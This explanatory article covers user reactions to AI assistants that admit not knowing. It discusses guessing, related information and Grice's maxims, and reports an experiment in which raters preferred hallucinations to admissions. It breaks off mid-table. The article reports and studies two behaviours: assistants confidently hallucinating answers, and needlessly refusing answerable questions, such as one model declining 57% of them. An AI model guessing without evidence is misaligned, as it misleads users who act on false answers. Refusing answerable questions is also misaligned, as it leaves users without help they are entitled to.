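# How users react when AI assistants say "I don't know", and when related or partial information helps

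## What counts as admitting a knowledge gap, and how users' reactions are measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language using large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of what the user has typed. A likely continuation isn't always true, so an assistant that lacks the answer to a question can still give a plausible one that is false or unsupported, which researchers call a hallucination. The assistant can also say that it does not know, and add whatever it does know about the subject. Users may not prefer the reply that serves them best, and findings about both preference and benefit depend a good deal on exactly what the assistant wrote and what the researchers measured.

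### The possible replies

Suppose a user asks whether the ferry to a nearby island takes bicycles on Sundays. The assistant has the ferry company's general policy, under which bicycles travel on the car deck for €4. It has no rule for Sundays. It could reply in any of these ways:

| Kind of reply | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|
| Guess | "Yes, the ferry takes bicycles on Sundays." |
| Bare admission | "I don't know." |
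| Explained admission | "I don't know. The company's pages give no rule for Sundays." |
| Flagged partial answer | "I can't find the Sunday rule. The ferry normally takes bicycles, so probably yes." |
| Flagged related information | "I can't find the Sunday rule. In general, bicycles travel on the car deck for €4." |
| Unflagged related information | "Bicycles travel on the car deck for €4." |
| Clarifying question | "Which route do you mean?" |

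The guess is a hallucination even if it turns out to be right, because the assistant has no information to support it. A partial answer makes a claim about Sundays, even if a tentative one, while related information leaves that question open. Either one is flagged if the reply states what is missing. Nothing in the table's unflagged version is false, but a hurried reader could easily take it as a yes. The clarifying question only delays the admission here, though it would help if the company had a different rule for each route and the assistant knew them all.

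A knowledge-gap admission is any reply in which the assistant says that it does not know, or cannot establish, what the user asked. This includes needless admissions, in which the assistant mistakenly says "I don't know" when it could have answered from the text available to it.

Researchers draw these lines in different places. They usually call not answering "abstention", and *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, treats it as a matter of degree. For a question x and a candidate reply y, the survey defines a value r(x, y) between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the assistant abstains fully, 0 means that it gives the reply, and anything between is partial abstention. Three scores, each also from 0 to 1, determine r: how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its reply, and how well the question and reply accord with human values. The assistant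 abstains if any score is 0 and answers if all three are 1. Otherwise, the designer chooses how to combine them, for instance by a weighted average. The ferry question raises no problem of values and somebody at the company could answer it, but the model's confidence should be low but above 0, which puts the reply in the partial range.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, on which the leading models of the time often guessed. Its definition of abstention is broad in another way, covering any reply that refrains from answering directly. This includes "I don't know", a caveat, a request for clarification and a detailed reply that answers only some aspects of the question. At least five of the seven ferry replies would qualify. The definition is reasonable for testing whether a model notices the gap, but the resulting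 score doesn't measure which of these replies a user would prefer.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, separates refusals from disclaimers. A disclaimer notes a limitation but still attempts the task, as when a model says it cannot be sure of Real Madrid's weekend line-up and offers a likely one. Under Pasch's labelling rule, a reply that does not attempt the task is a refusal, even if the model explains itself or suggests an alternative. In the ferry example, "Probably yes" would count as a disclaimer, but the flagged €4 policy would most likely count as a refusal, awkwardly grouped with a bare "I don't know". *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of questions that an image does not settle, partly avoids this problem by giving each reply one main label and separately marking whether it both refuses and makes a substantive attempt.

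### Why the assistant lacks the answer

The simplest cause is missing information. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a classification of refusals, gives the example of an obscure historical fact that sits in a national archive but was never in the model's training data. The ferry question also belongs here, but the assistant has some related information. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests models on documents with deliberate defects, has a separate category for information at the wrong level of detail, such as when a question asks for a city's average income and the document gives two people's salaries. Similarly, a general bicycle policy is too broad to answer a question about a Sunday rule. In these cases the assistant has something relevant to offer, but it can also most easily pass that information off as an answer.

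Sources can also conflict. The timetable might allow bicycles every day while a notice elsewhere on the company's site bans them on Sundays. *RefusalBench* gives the example of a company whose revenue is stated as both $10 million and $12 million. An assistant can report more when sources conflict than when they don't contain the answer, because it can give both versions and say where each came from.

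Some questions are unanswerable. For example, nobody can say today whether a ferry will have room for one more bicycle on a particular Sunday next summer. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) examines questions that break a formal rule, such as a request to divide by zero. Other questions have no agreed answer, and Kirichenko and colleagues note that more detail would not help with these. Questions with false premises are a related difficulty. If the ferry does not run on Sundays, a good reply corrects the user's assumption. That correction is an answer, although several benchmarks count it as an abstention.

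The last cause is a missing capability. A user might ask whether this morning's boat still has bicycle space. The booking system shows this, but an assistant without live data cannot see it. Pasch's example is a request for the current gold price. The assistant needs access to the right source to answer such questions, and more knowledge of the general subject would not help.

### Misunderstandings and policy refusals

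All four causes apply only when the assistant has understood the question. If it replies "Sorry, I didn't catch that", it admits a failure of comprehension, and rephrasing may be all the user needs to do. An assistant that answers a different question admits nothing, and Wen and colleagues classify replies that ignore or reframe the question as failures to follow instructions rather than as abstention. An ambiguous question falls between a misunderstanding and a knowledge gap. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The assistant understands the request and knows the arithmetic, but it needs the weight, and asking for it is the most useful thing it can do.

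In a policy refusal, the assistant declines for reasons of safety, law or ethics, whether or not it knows the answer. For example, a model asked how to hack a computer may reply that it cannot help with that request. Wen and colleagues' scheme bases policy refusals on a human-values score and knowledge gaps on the other two scores, but the word "abstention" covers both, as does "refusal" in much of the literature. Pasch distinguishes ethical from technical refusals and counts a reply that cites both kinds of reason as ethical. Technical refusals are closer to admissions of a knowledge gap, although they also include tasks the model cannot perform.

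Users have to make the same distinction, often with little information. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, used the sentence "I'm unable to answer that question" as their unexplained refusal. For their explained refusals, they added that the assistant had not found sufficient relevant information, or had found conflicting information. This gave a reason for the refusal and also made clear that the assistant didn't know the answer. Without it, participants could have suspected a content rule, so a difference in ratings between the two versions might not come from the explanation alone.

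### Ratings of single replies, and votes

The simplest measure is a response-level rating, in which the user judges a single reply. Nahar and colleagues asked, "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?", on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The same person can easily rate many replies, so researchers can directly compare an admission with a correct answer and a hallucination. But a low rating can have different causes. Someone who gives the bare ferry admission a 2 may think the assistant handled the question badly, or may think it did the only honest thing and still be annoyed at having no answer. The participants also rated prepared replies to questions the researchers had chosen, so they weren't relying on the answers. A cyclist who relied on a guess and was turned away at the quay would presumably rate that guess lower afterwards than when first reading it.

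Side-by-side votes come closer to real use, because people bring their own questions. On the website Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, sees replies from two models, and picks one or declares a tie. The win rate is the share of these comparisons in which users prefer a given reply. Among the nearly 50,000 comparisons that Pasch analysed, ordinary replies won 36%, lost 33% and tied in 31%. Because of the ties, the natural baseline for the win rate is 36%, not 50%.

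Votes do not record voters' reasons, as Pasch acknowledges, and visitors to such a site may not resemble users in general. The format also affects votes on admissions in particular, because voters see "I don't know" next to another model's reply, which may well contain an answer, right or wrong. In ordinary use, people see only one reply. Pasch also kept only single-turn conversations so that the votes would be easy to interpret, which puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage because their benefit comes in the next turn.

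### The System Usability Scale and other ratings of the whole assistant

System-level ratings ask for a verdict on the assistant after a period of use. The best-known instrument is the System Usability Scale, or SUS, which John Brooke devised at the computer maker Digital Equipment in the 1980s for office software. As Brooke (1995), in *SUS*, explains, users had often just spent a frustrating session on test tasks and would not have finished a long questionnaire. They mark their agreement with ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Odd-numbered statements are favourable and earn the mark minus 1. Even-numbered statements are unfavourable and earn 5 minus the mark. The researcher adds up the points and multiplies by 2.5, which gives a score from 0 to 100. Brooke's own worked example runs as follows, with the statements shortened:

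| Statement | Mark | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would like to use it often | 5 | 4 |
| 2. Needlessly complex | 4 | 1 |
| 3. Easy to use | 2 | 1 |
| 4. Would need technical help | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Functions fit together well | 2 | 1 |
| 6. Too inconsistent | 3 | 2 |
| 7. Most people would learn it fast | 2 | 1 |
| 8. Cumbersome | 4 | 1 |
| 9. Felt confident using it | 5 | 4 |
| 10. Had to learn a lot first | 2 | 3 |
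| Total | | 22 |

The score is 22 × 2.5 = 55, which is not a percentage. In a second article titled *SUS*, a retrospective written more than 25 years after he created the scale, Brooke cites an average of about 68 across thousands of questionnaires, so 55 is a poor result. Single items have no meaning on their own, and the total does not show what makes a system good or bad.

The HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), an entry in a university catalogue of questionnaires, rates the scale at only 23%, largely because the original paper reported no tests of reliability or validity. This is a fair criticism of the paper, but the rating is harsh on the scale itself, because later researchers did run such tests and Brooke's retrospective reports close agreement with longer questionnaires. The retrospective also reports only a modest correlation between SUS scores and how well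 people perform their tasks.

The more serious problem for studying knowledge gaps is that none of the ten statements concerns whether the system's output is true. An assistant that guesses fluently about every ferry could seem easy, consistent and pleasant to use, and score well. Researchers can use the scale to compare two whole assistants, as in *Supporting Construction Worker Well-Being with a Multi-Agent Conversational AI System* (2025), where one system scored 84.58 and a simpler one 71.88, but they cannot use it to trace such a difference to particular replies.

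Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Usability Scale in Chinese Users*, argue that SUS was developed for graphical interfaces and covers little of what matters in conversation. They adapted an 11-item chatbot scale that Borsci, Schmettow and colleagues (2022), in *A confirmatory factorial analysis of the Chatbot Usability Scale*, had derived from a longer one. Users rate whether the chatbot gave an appropriate amount of information, whether it gave only the information needed, and whether its responses felt accurate, which is different from whether they were accurate. Ratings on these items could differ when a reply adds related information. A user might find the €4 fare a fitting addition and still mark the reply down for including something they hadn't asked for.

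Nahar and colleagues built their system-level rating from 13 items on warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and willingness to use the assistant again. The answers were so strongly correlated (a Cronbach's alpha of .96, where 1 is the maximum) that the researchers averaged them into one score. The average is reliable, but it would tend to hide cases where admitting a knowledge gap made users trust an assistant more but find it less useful.

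### What users do and what they believe

Logs of real conversations show whether the user carried on. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023), a review of how researchers assess such systems, mentions longer engagement as a possible sign that people intend to keep using one. This sign is hard to interpret after an assistant admits it doesn't know something. A user who sends three more messages may be following up a helpful lead or rewording the same question in irritation, and one who leaves at once may have given up or gone to phone someone who knows the answer.

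Belief tests are a more direct measure. The researcher asks users the factual question after they have read the reply and compares their answers with the truth. This differs from perceived accuracy, which Nahar and colleagues measured by asking users how accurate an answer seemed, because people can doubt a reply and still absorb it. Nahar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an AI persona made up answers to 52% of a set of unanswerable questions. Users accepted the invented answer in more than half of those cases. Belief tests also capture reliance, meaning how far a user adopts or acts on what the assistant says, and they are the only one of these measures that would detect the harm when someone reads an unflagged fare as a yes.

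This test doesn't measure irritation or effort, and its design can distort the result. If every ferry in the experiment takes bicycles on Sundays, an assistant that guesses "yes" will appear to serve users well. The test also needs an "I'm not sure" option. Without one, users who have read a bare admission must pick yes or no, and about half of those who pick at random will appear to know the rule.

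## Why an admission might displease users, and why related information might help or mislead

An admission disappoints a user because it leaves the question unanswered. It can also disappoint by offering less than the user expects from a helpful speaker. The same expectation explains how related information can mislead, since a true sentence about bicycle fares can leave someone with a false belief about Sundays.

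### Grice's maxims and the ferry question

The standard account of what people expect from each other in conversation comes from the philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*. Grice starts from a Cooperative Principle, under which speakers contribute whatever the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. More specific expectations, called maxims, fall into four groups:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
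- Quality: try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

A bare "I don't know" satisfies Grice's maxim of Quality but gives very little information. Grice does not treat that as uncooperative when the speaker has nothing better to offer. In one of his examples, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The reply is vaguer than the planning requires, but naming a town would mean speaking without evidence, so the listener infers that the speaker doesn't know which town.

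The ferry assistant, by contrast, has the company's general bicycle policy. A cyclist who expects cooperation will assume that the assistant would have passed on anything useful, and will tend to read a bare admission as "I don't know, and I have nothing that would help." So even a bare admission can mislead, though only about what the assistant knows. The cyclist may then not ask the follow-up question that would have revealed the €4 fare.

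A guess breaks the rule about evidence, though the cyclist cannot tell. Unflagged related information is harder to classify because it is true. In Grice's best-known example, someone standing beside a stranded car says, "I am out of petrol," and a passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by has not said that the garage is open. But the remark would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so the driver takes that as part of the message. Grice calls such an unspoken message an implicature, and it can be false even when what the speaker says is true.

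The cyclist can reason the same way about the ferry. The cyclist asked about Sundays, and the assistant replied that bicycles travel on the car deck for €4. The assistant seems to be trying to help, so the fare must be relevant, and it is relevant only if the ferry takes bicycles on Sundays. The assistant could easily have added that it was unsure, but it didn't. The cyclist concludes that the answer is yes and sets off for the quay.

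Under Grice's account, the cyclist could also have inferred, as in the French example, that the assistant said so little because it knew no more. I think the form of the question decides which inference a reader draws. "Somewhere in the South of France" clearly doesn't name a town, but a reader who asked a yes-or-no question and got a fare can easily assume an unspoken "yes". Related information is therefore most likely to mislead after a yes-or-no question.

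Grice notes that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause. "I can't find the Sunday rule" is such a clause, and it lets the cyclist treat the fare as only a price. But Grice also observes that listeners may look for a point in surplus information and be misled. Even after reading the admission, the cyclist may wonder why the assistant mentioned the fare and lean towards thinking the answer is yes.

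Grice was writing about people, but Kaplan argued in the 1970s, in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, that users would extend the same assumptions to a machine, because a system that converses in ordinary language leads them to expect the ordinary conventions. *Communication in standardized research situations* argues similarly that study participants assume, often wrongly, that whatever the experimenter tells them is informative and relevant. Participants in rating experiments may therefore suppose that somebody included a fare in a prepared reply for a reason.

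### Cooperative answering in database systems

Kaplan was interested in the practical problem that databases of the time gave correct, literal answers that often left people worse informed than they realised. In *An overview of cooperative answering in databases*, Minker (1998) traces the attempt to fix this, known as cooperative answering, to Aravind Joshi and Bonnie Webber at the University of Pennsylvania, where Kaplan also worked. The approach started from Grice's maxims.

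Suppose a university database contains no linguistics courses, and someone asks it, "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" The literal answer, "None", suggests that the students did well. Kaplan called this kind of reply stonewalling and gave another example, in which a user has to ask four questions about a course to discover that nobody taught it that term.

Kaplan's program, CO-OP, handled the linguistics question as follows:

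1. It read the question as naming four sets (students, Fs, linguistics and courses) and the links between them.
2. It ran the whole query. If that produced any results, it simply reported them.
3. If the result was empty, it ran each connected part of the query separately. Were there any students? Any courses? Any linguistics courses? Any students with Fs in courses of any kind?
4. It reported the smallest part that came back empty: "I don't know of any linguistics courses."

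The reply still implies that no student got an F in linguistics, so the user loses nothing. The extra checks take computing time only when the original query fails. The wording also avoids presenting a gap in the records as a fact about the world, as "None" does. If a ferry database answered "None" to a question about Sunday restrictions, a cyclist would reasonably conclude that there weren't any.

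CO-OP could also say that it had no answer and then offer related information. In Kaplan's sample session, a hypothetical head of department looking for research money asks what NASA Headquarters sponsors in numerical methods. CO-OP finds no such projects and no false assumption to correct, so it replies that it doesn't know of anything in that area and lists everything else that NASA Headquarters sponsors. The projects look unpromising, but the head of department decides to get in touch with NASA anyway and asks for a contact. The list helps by suggesting a next step, though it doesn't answer the question. Because Kaplan invented this user, the session shows only how such a reply could help.

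*Preventing False Inferences*, by Joshi, Webber and Weischedel, examines replies that are true but invite a false conclusion. It uses a stricter version of Grice's maxim of Quality, which requires speakers to add information when their words may imply something they believe is false. For example, most associate professors have tenure, so if someone asks whether Sam is an associate professor and he is one without tenure, a good reply is "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure." If a student asks to drop a course after the deadline, "No" is correct, but it suggests that nothing can help. A cooperative adviser would add that the student can take an incomplete and ask for more time.

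Their rule does not quite cover the ferry example, because the assistant does not know whether the ferry bans bicycles on Sundays. It does not believe that "yes" is false, so it could follow the rule and still leave the cyclist convinced that the answer is yes. The rule also needs Grice's requirement of evidence, so that speakers avoid implying things they lack grounds to assert. Under that requirement, an assistant that does not know the answer should say so.

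Another technique, relaxation, loosens the question until it has an answer. *An Overview of Cooperative Answering* (Gaasterland, Godfrey and Minker, 1992) gives the example of a traveller who wants to fly from Paris Orly to Washington Dulles between 17:00 and 21:00. If nothing matches, the system can offer a flight at 21:05. The traveller can see that this falls outside the requested hours, whereas the ferry fare has no such visible mismatch.

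Whether an answer that nearly fits a request is useful depends on why the user set the limit it breaks. *Cooperative Answers in Database Systems*, a 1992 overview by Gaasterland, Godfrey and colleagues, describes a traveller who refuses to pass through New York's JFK airport. A route to Paris through JFK is useless to that person, however well it fits the rest of the request. The overview also warns that a system that misjudges the user's goal can be less cooperative than one that never tried to work it out. But a system that judges the goal correctly can save the user a question. For example, when asked whether a yellow car had gone by, one early system would add the name of the street.

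### Effort, expectations and the wish for a definite answer

These researchers were designing replies, and did not test whether users liked them. Three ideas from psychology give more direct predictions about ratings.

The effort heuristic is the habit of treating apparent effort as a sign of quality. Pasch uses it to predict that users will prefer longer refusals, because elaboration looks like care even when the content is much the same. If the heuristic also applies to knowledge gaps, users should prefer an explained admission to a bare one, and should welcome almost any added information. But longer replies often do contain more useful information, so a preference for them is weak evidence for the heuristic. A better test would add a sentence that is as long as a useful one but that the user plainly doesn't need. It is also unclear how much effort people attribute to a program that writes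 a paragraph in a second or two. A statement of what was checked, such as "I checked the timetable and the notices page", may signal effort better than another paragraph of related information.

According to expectation violation theory, people react to a breach of their expectations based on how surprising it is and what it suggests about the other party's intentions. An admission should therefore displease users more when they thought the assistant would know. The missing Sunday rule is a fairly ordinary fact, so "I don't know" may surprise them, whereas nobody expects an assistant to know how full a ferry will be next summer. Kocielnik et al. (2019) note that when products failed to meet inflated expectations of their usability, users were less satisfied and less willing to use them. Users should likewise be more displeased by an admission if the assistant's makers advertise it as knowing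 everything.

The part of the theory about intentions suggests that users will forgive an admission more readily than a policy refusal, because a refusal on ethical grounds can imply that the user asked for something improper, while a lack of information does not. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a study of policy refusals, draw a similar distinction from research on human conversation, that speakers who say they are unable to help take the blame themselves, while those who cite a moral objection place it on the person asking. Pasch also gives the opposing argument that a policy refusal can look responsible, while an admission can look incompetent, particularly if the question seemed easy.

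The need for cognitive closure is the desire for a definite answer and discomfort with open questions. It varies between people, and time pressure can increase it. People with a strong need for closure should rate both bare and explained admissions poorly and a confident guess well. They should rate a partial answer such as "probably yes" above related information, because it leans one way. The flagged €4 fare doesn't help settle the question about Sunday, so it shouldn't improve their ratings, whereas the effort heuristic predicts that the added sentence will help. Researchers can measure this need in rating experiments and test whether it affects the ratings.

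### When extra information is worth having: an illustrative model

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate when each reply leaves the user better off, regardless of how users rate it. Values are in minutes of the user's time. A bare "I don't know" has a value of zero, so the other values show how much better or worse a reply is than that admission.

A guess is right with probability p. A right answer brings a benefit B, and acting on a wrong one causes a loss L:

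Value of a guess = pB − (1 − p)L

A guess therefore beats a bare admission only if p is greater than L/(B + L). For related information, u is the chance that it proves useful, V is its benefit if it does, and t is the time it takes to read. The remaining term, m, is the chance that the user mistakes it for an answer and is wrong as a result:

Value of related information = uV − t − mL

Two people ask the ferry question. One is a day-tripper who has never used the ferry, and the other runs cycling tours and knows the general policy. The guess "yes" has a 70% chance of being right for both of them. A right answer saves 20 minutes of searching, and a wrong one means a 120-minute wait for a boat that does take bicycles.

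The day-tripper has a 50% chance of finding the fare useful, compared with 2% for the tour operator. If the reply is unflagged, half of day-trippers take it for a yes, and 30% of those are wrong, so m is 0.15. A flag cuts the share who take it for a yes to 10%, and m to 0.03. The tour operator misreads an unflagged reply 2% of the time and never misreads a flagged one.

| | Day-tripper | Tour operator |
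|---|---|---|
| Chance that the fare is useful (u) | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Benefit if useful (V) | 10 | 10 |
| Reading time (t) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of being misled, flagged (m) | 0.03 | 0 |
| Chance of being misled, unflagged (m) | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| **Value of flagged related information** | **0.9** | **−0.3** |
| **Value of a bare admission** | **0** | **0** |
| **Value of unflagged related information** | **−13.5** | **−1.0** |
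| **Value of a guess** | **−22** | **−22** |

The day-tripper does best with the flagged fare and the tour operator with the bare admission because the chance of usefulness, u, differs between them. That difference has more to do with what the operator already knows than with expertise as such. If the assistant instead reported that the company had issued a new Sunday timetable the day before, the operator's u might rise to 0.5, and the flagged reply would be worth 4.5 minutes. Whether professionals actually weigh replies this way would need to be tested.

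For the day-tripper, the result depends heavily on m. The flagged reply scores below zero once more than one reader in eight takes it for a yes, so a flag in small print after three paragraphs about fares might not be enough. The formula scores this reply a little too low because it gives no credit when someone misreads the reply and happens to be right. Counting those cases raises the threshold to about one in five but doesn't change the order of the replies in the table.

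Whether guessing makes sense depends on how much time a wrong guess wastes. If the next suitable boat leaves after 20 minutes rather than 120, the guess is worth 8 minutes to either person, more than any other reply. If the tour operator is with eleven customers, a wrong guess wastes 120 minutes for each of twelve people, and the value of guessing drops to −418 minutes. The value of the flagged fare stays at −0.3, because the operator never mistakes it for an answer.

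An assistant could also ask whether the user wants related information before giving it: "I can't find the Sunday rule. Would you like the general policy?" Li and colleagues distinguish such offers from replies that supply an alternative. An offer spares the tour operator most of the reading, but the day-tripper has to send another message to get the information. It makes more sense for a page of background than for a single sentence about a fare.

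In the model, ratings and benefits could also differ because L is zero for participants who only rate prepared replies. The guess is then worth 14 minutes to the day-tripper, related information is worth 4.5 with or without a flag, and the bare admission is still worth nothing. A rater who used these values would rank the guess first, although it is the worst of the four replies for a day-tripper who acts on it.

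## Experiments on plain and explained admissions

In February 2026, Nahar and colleagues tested 599 adults in the United States to see whether people who only rate replies prefer confident falsehoods (hallucinations) to honest admissions of not knowing. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with hallucinations, and much less satisfied with admissions. A short explanation made admissions more acceptable when they were rare, but had little effect when they were frequent. But participants rated the assistant as a whole about the same whether or not it had admitted to any gaps.

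### How the experiment worked

Each participant clicked a button to send each of 18 questions and watched the reply appear as if a live assistant were typing it. The researchers had prepared all the replies four months earlier with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. For each question, the researchers had a model write a correct answer of two short sentences, then change important details to produce a believable false answer, or hallucination. For a question about whether American lawyers can lie on a client's behalf, the correct answer was that strict ethical rules forbid it, and the hallucination was that lawyers may exaggerate if it helps the case. The researchers compared every hallucination with the benchmark's reference answer and used two other models to check that it did not imply the correct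 one. They used the first 36 questions that passed and gave each participant half of them.

An explained admission gave one of two reasons, missing information or conflicting information, and a bare one gave none. Participants fell into five groups of about 120:

- One group saw an assistant that always answered, with nine correct answers and nine hallucinations.
- Two groups saw two admissions, eight correct answers and eight hallucinations. The admissions were bare for one group and explained for the other.
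- Two groups saw four admissions, seven correct answers and seven hallucinations, again with either bare or explained admissions.

For each question, some participants got a correct answer, others a hallucination and others an admission, so differences in ratings come from the kind of reply, not the question. After each reply, participants rated their satisfaction and how confident the assistant seemed. They also rated the accuracy of answers, but not of admissions. At the end, they rated the assistant as a whole.

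### A false answer rated above no answer

The average satisfaction ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows:

| Group | Correct answers | Hallucinations | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two bare admissions | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two explained admissions | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four bare admissions | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four explained admissions | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

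Participants rated false answers about three-quarters of a point lower than true ones, and bare admissions roughly 1.8 points lower still. Bare admissions averaged 1.23, close to the lowest possible score, so at least three-quarters of their individual ratings must have been 1.

Participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at about 3.9 out of 5 and that of hallucinations at about 3.1, so they did not simply mistake the hallucinations for correct answers. Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction depends on more than perceived accuracy, and that people may value a definite answer for its own sake. They warn that training models on such preferences could teach them to guess.

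The ratings do not show that people knowingly prefer a false answer, though. An accuracy rating of 3.1 is about the middle of the scale, which could mean that most participants were unsure, or that some saw through the hallucinations while others believed them completely. In that second case, much of the satisfaction could have come from people who thought the answer was correct. A sharper test would check whether hallucinations that participants rated 1 or 2 for accuracy also scored above admissions. Others could run this test because the researchers have published their data.

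The instructions may also have influenced the ranking. Participants read that the study was about how well people judge the accuracy of AI-generated text, which probably made them more suspicious than ordinary users. They still rated hallucinations well above admissions, and less suspicious readers might have rated hallucinations even higher.

People are more favourable when asked about admissions in general. At the end of the session, participants gave an average of 4.12 out of 5 to the statement that it is more ethical for AI systems to refuse than to risk giving false information, and 3.72 to the statement that they feel reassured when a system acknowledges its limits instead of guessing. (The researchers list both items as reverse-coded, so these figures show approval only if they are the answers before reversal.) Opinion was evenly balanced, at 3.03, on whether some answer is better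 than none. In *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering* (2025), a survey of people who use language models in software engineering, respondents similarly considered correctness and freedom from hallucination the most important qualities, and the ability to answer less critical.

These opinions do not necessarily contradict the low scores. But asking users what they want and asking them to score individual replies could lead developers to opposite conclusions about how often an assistant should admit that it does not know something.

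### Easy questions and nothing at stake

The choice of questions probably made the admissions look worse. The researchers skipped obscure topics, where users might expect an assistant to lack information, and included questions such as whether tap water is safe to drink, what happens if you swallow gum, and whether brown sugar is healthier than white. Most users would expect a modern assistant to have information about these, so "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" is hardly a believable reason for not answering. A participant who already had an opinion might have thought the assistant incompetent.

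All but a few of the questions also had a settled answer, so most of the admissions looked needless. One partial exception was a question about what we know will happen to bitcoin over the next twenty years if it has risen over the last twenty. Nobody knows, and it would have been correct to say so and explain why, but "I'm unable to answer that question" gives the user no information about bitcoin. The experiment therefore shows how people react when an assistant fails to answer ordinary questions, the case in which expectation violation theory predicts the most displeasure.

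Participants also had no use for the answers. They received $2.94 for completing the session, whatever they believed afterwards. One question was how to prevent someone from choking during a seizure. A plausible false answer to that question doesn't harm someone taking an online survey, but it could be dangerous in a real emergency.

Admissions probably also fared worse because participants could not follow up. A real user who reads that the assistant found conflicting information can ask what the conflict is, and one who learns that it found too little can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health support, argues for studying refusals over the course of a conversation. It concerns sensitive requests, but the point also applies to knowledge gaps, because much of an admission's value depends on what the user does next.

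Finally, the admissions contained no information about the topic. Correct answers and hallucinations were two sentences long, while admissions were one sentence, sometimes followed by a reason. The low scores could therefore reflect the missing answer, the missing information or the apparent lack of effort. Testing admissions that included related information would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. For example, when asked about washing chicken before cooking it, the assistant could have said that it couldn't give a recommendation and then described how raw poultry can spread bacteria. Nahar and colleagues note that real systems may give richer replies, including partial answers, redirections and clarification requests.

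### Explanations, and how often users see them

Earlier research had found that people dislike a curt denial. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways for a model to turn down a request: a baseline of a brief denial with no reason, and factual, diverting and opinionated styles. One study covered requests that the model could not fulfil because of its technical limitations, and the other covered requests that social policy restrictions ruled out.

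Participants found the baseline significantly more frustrating and significantly less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally appreciated the diverting style. This result only partly applies to knowledge gaps, because one study concerned policy refusals, and technical limitations are not always missing facts. A user who cannot get one kind of help may welcome another, but that does not show that someone who wants a particular fact will welcome a different one.

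Later experiments confirmed that giving a reason helps. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found this for policy refusals, although users still preferred an assistant that did what they asked. Nahar and colleagues largely assumed that explanations help and studied when they stop helping.

When two of the 18 replies were admissions, adding a half-sentence explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, even though the explanation gave no information about the topic. Explained admissions still scored more than a point below hallucinations. When four replies were admissions, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41. This increase was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.39, so a modest benefit is possible. The explanation's effect was significantly larger with two admissions than with four, which is evidence that frequency matters.

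Users may accept a reason as long as it seems exceptional. One report of conflicting sources makes the assistant sound careful, but by the fourth admission it may just seem poorly informed. A simpler possibility is that participants tired of a stock phrase rather than of admissions as such. Those who saw two explained admissions read each of the two reasons once, while those who saw four read each twice, in nearly identical words. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by showing participants four admissions, each with a different, specific reason, such as "The two studies I found disagree about whether this is safe." If satisfaction stayed near 1.9, repetition would be the problem.

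The experiment could not show much about how the frequency of bare admissions affects satisfaction. Satisfaction was the same whether participants saw two or four, but it was already so low that it could hardly fall further. The experiment also did not cover very frequent admissions. Its higher rate, 22%, was based on how often another model had refused harmless prompts in a benchmark. Nahar and colleagues also cite a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 wrongly declined to answer 57% of answerable questions, and users might react quite differently to an assistant like that.

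It is also unclear why the explanations worked. When admissions were rare, participants put the assistant's confidence at 29% after a plain one and 34% after an explained one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The question was also odd, because it was about the assistant's confidence in "its answer" when it had not given one. Explanations that cited missing information worked as well as those that cited conflicting information, although a conflict suggests that the assistant had found something it could have passed on. The effort heuristic could still explain the effect, since both reasons imply that the assistant had looked for an answer.

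Explanations had one benefit that lasted when admissions were frequent. After the session, the researchers asked participants how far they saw refusals by AI systems as frustrating, a sign of failure, and so on. Those who had seen explained admissions were less negative by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and the difference was about as large after four admissions as after two. The researchers describe this measure as exploratory, but the result suggests that repeated explanations can make people less negative about refusals even when they do little for satisfaction with each reply.

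### Ratings of the whole assistant

The system-level rating did not differ significantly among the five groups. However, Nahar and colleagues found that participants' average satisfaction with all 18 replies was slightly lower when the assistant gave two explained admissions than when it always answered (3.21 versus 3.38).

The drop in average satisfaction comes mostly from the low scores of the two admissions. They scored 1.9 on average, when they would otherwise have scored about 3.4. That lowers the total by about three points and the average of all 18 replies by 0.16. Participants did not become less satisfied with the other 16 replies.

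The published comparison also involves the mildest case, in which admissions were both rare and explained. The averages for the remaining groups follow from the ratings of each type of reply and the number of times it appeared:

| Group | Average satisfaction with all 18 replies | Rating of the whole assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Always answered | 3.38 | 3.35 |
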